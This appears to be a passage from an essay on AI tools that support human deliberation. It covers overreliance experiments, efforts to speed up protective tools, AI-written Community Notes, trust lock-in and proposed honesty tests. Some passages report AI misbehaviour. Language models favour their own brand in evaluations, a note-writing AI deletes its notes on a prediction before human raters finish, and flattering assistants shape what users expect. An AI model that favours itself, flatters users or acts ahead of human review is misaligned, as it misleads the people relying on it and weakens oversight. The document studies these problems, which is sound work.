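People could spend the time AI saves them on harder thinking, but the experiments offer little support for this. Shen and Tamkin's programmers saved no significant time, and in the water-contamination experiment described earlier, people who had AI throughout gained less from twenty extra minutes than people without it. Neither study gave people a harder problem to work on with the effort they had saved, so the idea remains largely untested. Liu and colleagues also warn that harder skills can depend on easier ones, as algebra does on fractions. A committee that wanted the benefit would have to plan for it, for instance by adding an hour of debate for every hour saved on reading.

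Tools could also teach people instead of replacing their effort, and this reply has the most evidence. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm but didn't remove it. The results for the hint users and the programmers who asked about concepts also support this reply.

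A personalized learning tool could give less help as the user improves. For a new council member's first few planning cases, it might list all the main considerations. After that, the member would write the list and the tool would point out what was missing. Eventually it would comment only on serious omissions. Wu and colleagues suggest similar features for AI tools in general, including delayed help and partial hints.

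Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will be enough as long as people can always get a complete answer elsewhere. In their second experiment, most people asked for answers even though hints were just as easy to get. They call the features "band-aids" and want developers to judge AI partly by what people can do without it.

People could also alternate between working with AI and working alone. In the committee of ten, a different three members might read each plan without AI. This would raise the chance of catching the flaw from 50% to about 74%, and everyone would stay in practice. The committee would need to make sure that those members didn't use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, after stricter warnings.

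## Whether useful tools will be built, trusted and adopted in time

All the safeguards described so far assume that a good tool exists before the decision is made and that the people deciding use it. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought's Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people can influence when such tools arrive, and that far more people should try.

### The case for building some tools early

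The argument starts from the claim that some uses of AI reduce the dangers that AI progress creates. These uses include tools that help people foresee problems or reach agreements, and research on protections against particular threats, such as screening systems that stop anyone from making a pandemic virus. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) lists 19 candidate uses, including forecasts on demand and confidential ways to check that rivals are keeping a deal.

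Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt then argue that developers can influence when a particular tool arrives. They don't expect anyone to bring one forward by decades, because the market will eventually pay for most valuable tools. Extra effort might speed up a commercially attractive tool by only weeks or months, but it might speed up one that investors neglect or haven't imagined by a year or more.

Even a few months could matter if they change the order of events. A system for verifying a treaty on AI is worth much more before the weapons it covers exist than afterwards. In answer to people who would leave hard policy questions for AI to solve later, Finnveden similarly argued that AI might become able to cause the problems before it can analyse them.

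Speeding up a protective tool helps most when the tool and the danger it addresses would otherwise arrive at about the same time, though people seldom know in advance when that is the case. Suppose each is equally likely to come first, and the gap between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months. Bringing the tool forward by three months raises its chance of coming first from 50% to about 60%. If the tool was instead expected two years after the danger, the same three months would raise its chance only from about 2% to 4%.

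### How to bring a tool forward

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to speed up the development of useful AI tools. For example, a group that wants a tool for finding mistakes in draft policies could collect past policies whose mistakes later came to light. Developers could use these to train the tool and measure progress. The group could also write scaffolding, which is software that guides a model through a task, for instance by making it list a policy's assumptions and look for evidence against each one. The next generation of models may make this software obsolete, but it could still be worth writing if the policy is due before those models arrive.

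The other two levers involve less programming. As AI does more of the research, progress on a tool will depend on how much computing power companies and governments give it, so the group could try to persuade them to give it more. The group could also remove obstacles to adoption, such as a confusing interface or a lack of privacy protection that keeps officials from uploading their drafts.

People can do most of this work without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes broad agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that about 30% of people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

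### Whether the market would do it anyway

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that charitable money might only replace commercial investment, and that later AI systems might redo the work for almost nothing. But the market could take a year or two to catch up, and a temporary lead is enough if it comes at a crucial time. Forethought recommends choosing tools that investors neglect and work that will stay slow, such as studies with human participants.

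Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has a more specific reason for expecting gaps. Its *Request for Proposals* predicts that companies will fix blatant factual errors but leave many subtle errors and biases that don't hurt sales. This seems plausible for deliberation tools. Customers will pay for faster search, but many remedies for overreliance make a tool less pleasant to use, and a company has little to gain from telling users to take longer to decide.

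Charitable money may not fill these gaps either. Coefficient Giving planned to give $8–10 million to AI projects on forecasting and sound reasoning. In February 2026 it announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer proposals than planned.

### Whether it speeds up AI in general

A tool meant to help people keep up with AI could also make AI advance faster. Forethought thinks this effect is small for a tool like a negotiation aid, which might attract investment to AI but might also draw talented people away from research that advances it. Tools that automate research are a harder case, because methods that work in one field can help in others. The same is true of training models to monitor their own thinking, discussed in an earlier section.

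In the illustration above, suppose the work that brings the tool forward by three months also brings the danger forward by one month. The tool's chance of coming first then rises to about 57% instead of 60%, and everyone has one month less for other preparation. The work is still worthwhile if the better chance of having the tool in time matters more than the lost month.

Coefficient Giving considered this risk and judged that its grants would probably do more good than harm, partly because the sums were modest. This is reasonable, since a few million dollars can matter a lot in a small field while barely affecting AI as a whole. But the argument is weaker if Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt persuade AI companies to devote large amounts of computing power to these tools.

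### When AI does the building

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that models used to be too weak for these tools, but that many useful tools could now run on existing models if someone put in the work to build them. As AI takes over that work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly. The hard parts will then be paying for the computing power, getting people to trust the right tools, and finding out whether a tool is any good.

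In 2025, Elicit and Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, held a hackathon that gave an early indication of how easy it was becoming to build tools. About 40 people took part, and the judges chose three of the nine projects to share $10,000. One of the opening speakers said participants could get a working demo by pasting a project description into an AI coding tool and telling it a few times to continue.

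One team built a program to look for errors serious enough to justify retracting a scientific paper and tried it on 100 papers. Other entries turned news pages into forecasting questions, looked for the crux of newspaper debates, and helped users score their options in a decision. Some had no working demo, and the developer of the decision tool seemed unimpressed by the AI's suggestions. The speaker had also asked how to tell whether a tool improves people's thinking or is just fun to play with, which can't be determined from a demo.

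Making tools cheaper to build also helps people with bad intentions. Tracking misinformation well now takes editorial judgment and expertise, and Forethought thinks responsible organizations tend to have more of both. If computing power can replace that judgment and expertise, a propagandist could build an equally polished tool.

### A tool in daily use

Community Notes, the service on X described earlier, began to accept notes from AI writers in September 2025, so people no longer had to write every note themselves. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the daily number of approved notes had risen by 86% a year later. They work for SpaceXAI, the company behind the service. The company's own AI writer produced 52% of the approved notes in June 2026. Of 65 AI accounts that began the entry test, 32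 published notes, and 19 were still active.

Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human ones, but their figures suggest that AI notes also replaced some human ones. If the June share still held in September, people were writing at most 89 approved notes for every 100 a year earlier. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different periods.

Notes are now easy to write, so raters' time has become the scarce resource. A note needs about ten ratings to win approval, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. SpaceXAI's note writer therefore predicts which posts are worth a note, and deletes its own notes if they seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. People must still approve a note before it appears, but the writer can now delete one based on a prediction before they have finished rating it.

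*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), an outside test, found less impressive results. Raters approved 13% of an AI writer's notes and 18% of human notes, and the successful human notes won approval sooner. The AI was at a disadvantage because its notes went up later and so collected fewer ratings, but it still had a higher approval rate than about 85% of individual human writers.

X's rules partly explain such delays. AI writers with a strong record get a larger supply of posts, typically about three hours old, while newcomers start with a small supply, typically about ten hours old. This favours established writers, but their position still depends on how people rate their notes.

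### How a worse tool could keep its place

Trust lock-in is more dangerous, because users keep trusting an undeserving tool when they rely on that tool to judge which tools to trust. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a city council uses tool A to find serious faults in planning proposals. Out of 100 faults, A finds 70. A new rival, B, finds 85, of which A finds 65 and misses 20.

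The council has no independent list of faults, so its staff ask A to check B's work. If A repeats its earlier judgments, the comparison looks like this:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults found, out of 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Faults found, out of the 70 that A recognizes | 70 | 65 |
| Apparent false alarms | 0 | 20 |

The better tool appears to miss five faults and report twenty that don't exist, so the council keeps A. Over time, its staff get more used to A's reports and practise finding faults themselves less. The council could discover its mistake by planting known faults in old proposals and testing both tools on them, or by checking which faults emerged after construction.

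A tool might also favour itself more directly. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two AI systems' names after each word. GPT-4o showed no clear preference when it had no information about which model it was. When told it was ChatGPT, its pairings favoured GPT over Gemini 94% of the time. When falsely told it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time.

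Matching words differs greatly from recommending a product, but Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. Telling Gemini to be neutral did not change its word choices. A council that asks an AI to compare suppliers should therefore remove the product names first.

This favouritism may not extend to the text a model writes. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses data from a study in which models favoured AI-written text, and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own. The two results are compatible, because a model could favour its own name without favouring its own text. A shared preference for AI-written text could still put a human adviser's report at a disadvantage.

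Commercial assistants' preferences may also grow stronger with use. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that assistants consistently favour certain brands and institutions, and suggests that users' positive reactions to a recommendation could reinforce it.

### Why early differences could grow

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that the better people reason, the easier it is for them to choose tools that improve their reasoning. For example, suppose people choose between two tools every year. The better choice raises their chance of choosing well next time by five percentage points, and the worse choice lowers it by five. If they start with a 60% chance of choosing well, they gain one point on average in the first year. If misleading tools have already reduced their chance to 40%, they lose one point on average, and the gap between the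 two cases keeps widening.

AI adds two feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Users also get used to the AI they have. If early assistants flatter them, users may come to expect flattery, and an honest competitor will struggle to sell its product.

Several forces limit deception. People who realize they have been misled look for new sources, and events sometimes show that a belief was wrong. Sustained deception used to need many willing helpers, and the worse it became, the fewer people would help. Forethought worries that AI could replace those helpers, and could change what people read faster than they and their institutions can adapt. It still thinks reasoning could become much better or much worse.

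*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) uses speculative fiction to describe a bleaker possibility, in which people use AI to defend their false beliefs, perhaps indefinitely. More capable AI wouldn't necessarily correct those beliefs, because it could also produce better excuses for them. A reader of Forethought's essay suggested that the larger task may be getting people to want an accurate picture. People who feel threatened may care more about staying loyal to their group than about being accurate, and a faster fact-checker wouldn't change that.

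### When only a few people have the best tools

Good tools can also do harm if only a few people have them. Forethought warns that whoever has the best tools could turn better information into money or political influence, then use that to stay ahead. For example, a property developer with an excellent AI system might find every weakness in a town's planning rules, while the residents who object have only a free chatbot.

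Unequal access is a particular problem for public deliberation. If ministers can understand an issue in two days and the public still needs two months, the ministers may be ready to decide before anyone else has had time to object. Faster briefings would shorten the debate without helping most people take part in it. Publishing the briefings with their sources, in a form anyone can question, would reduce this gap.

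Forethought is unsure whether a privileged group could keep its own information accurate while misleading everyone else. The group's AI systems might learn from the same polluted public sources and mislead its members too. That would give powerful people a selfish reason to protect public information, though perhaps not until the damage was hard to undo.

### Testing tools for honesty and bias

One response is to give people better grounds for trust than a tool's popularity. Forethought's note on collective epistemics proposes "epistemic virtue evals", which are public tests of whether an AI system is honest, unbiased and clear. They could include:

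- a flip test, in which a model assesses the same safety failure twice, once when its own developer is responsible and once when a rival is
- a flattery test, in which users with opposite opinions ask the same question
- a calibration test, which scores the model's stated probabilities against what happened
- a precision test, which lists every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and penalizes any that are false.

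The precision test would support what Forethought calls "pedantic mode", in which a model avoids statements that are even ambiguously misleading. Such a mode would be tiresome in conversation but useful in a briefing on a treaty. Few people would look up the results, so Forethought would publish rankings designed for journalists. It would also change the tests from time to time so that developers couldn't train models just to pass them.

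The council in the earlier example would need more than one kind of test. A flip test might show that A favours its own brand, but it wouldn't reveal the 20 faults that only B finds. For that, the council would still need faults it had confirmed some other way.

People may not trust a tool even if it passes fair tests. One reader told Forethought that half the public might see even an unbiased model as left-wing and the other half as right-wing, and suggested building a model whose training data are all public. Experts could then check the data for bias, but most people would still have to decide which experts to believe. Letting people with opposing politics write the test questions together might help more, much as Community Notes requires approval from people who usually disagree.

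Forethought also wants tools to keep audit trails, so that outsiders can inspect how they reached a disputed answer. In a 2024 essay on AI for epistemics, it suggested that an independent organization evaluate how truthful popular AI systems are. Forethought also said legislation could help or hinder the spread of trustworthy information from AI.

Builders make thousands of small choices that no test will cover, so their incentives matter. A company that earns money from engagement has a reason to make a tool flattering, while a public body may lack the computing power to build a good one. Forethought's answer is the outside audits described earlier, but the auditors would need funding that the companies don't control.

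Forethought also warns careful developers against holding back for fear of trust lock-in, because some tool will gain the advantage of being first anyway. This conflicts somewhat with the earlier advice to introduce AI advisors slowly, beginning with reversible decisions. A council could follow both by starting soon and keeping its records in a format that another supplier's tool can read.

### Projects since 2025

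The Future of Life Foundation has paid people to work on such tools full-time. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on pilot projects, from July to October 2025. Someone at the foundation later told a reader of Forethought's newsletter that several projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, but that it hadn't decided whether to run more fellowships.

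In June 2026 FLF announced a competition, with about $200,000 in prizes, for AI methods that turn a messy dispute into a body of evidence that others can check and extend (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026, *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*). The test cases were the origin of COVID-19, whether a particle collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for people.

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how much work remains after the evidence has been gathered. In 2024 two people debated the question for 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both judges decided that the virus had come from animals. But six independent analyses of the same evidence gave results that spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Finding the documents faster would not have resolved that disagreement. A tool that showed which assumptions caused the differences might have helped, for instance by revealing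 where an analyst had counted two related facts as independent evidence.

### People with the tightest deadlines

FLF says it hopes to use the resulting tools to guide its own strategy, which could affect millions of dollars of spending a year. That would be a useful trial, but a foundation can usually postpone a grant, so it faces less time pressure than a government that must reply during a military crisis or an AI company that may lose ground to a competitor if it delays a release.

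Coefficient Giving says that people are rapidly adopting AI models for high-stakes decisions in law, academia and policy. But someone who asks a general chatbot for an answer isn't necessarily using a tool designed to help them deliberate. The public bodies discussed earlier, such as Camden Council, used more specialized tools, but in slower settings.

Leaders are unlikely to learn a new system in the middle of a crisis. They may also handle secret documents that they can't share with an outside company, and their security staff may need months to approve any software. If approval takes nine months and training takes three, a tool that becomes available three months before a crisis won't be ready to use in time, even though it came first in the race that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe.

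An office could prepare before the right tool exists. It could approve a secure system that accepts new models as they appear, decide who may see the results, and rehearse past crises using AI briefings with planted errors. If officials lacked time to check a briefing in rehearsal, they could ask for a shorter one or assign someone solely to look for mistakes.
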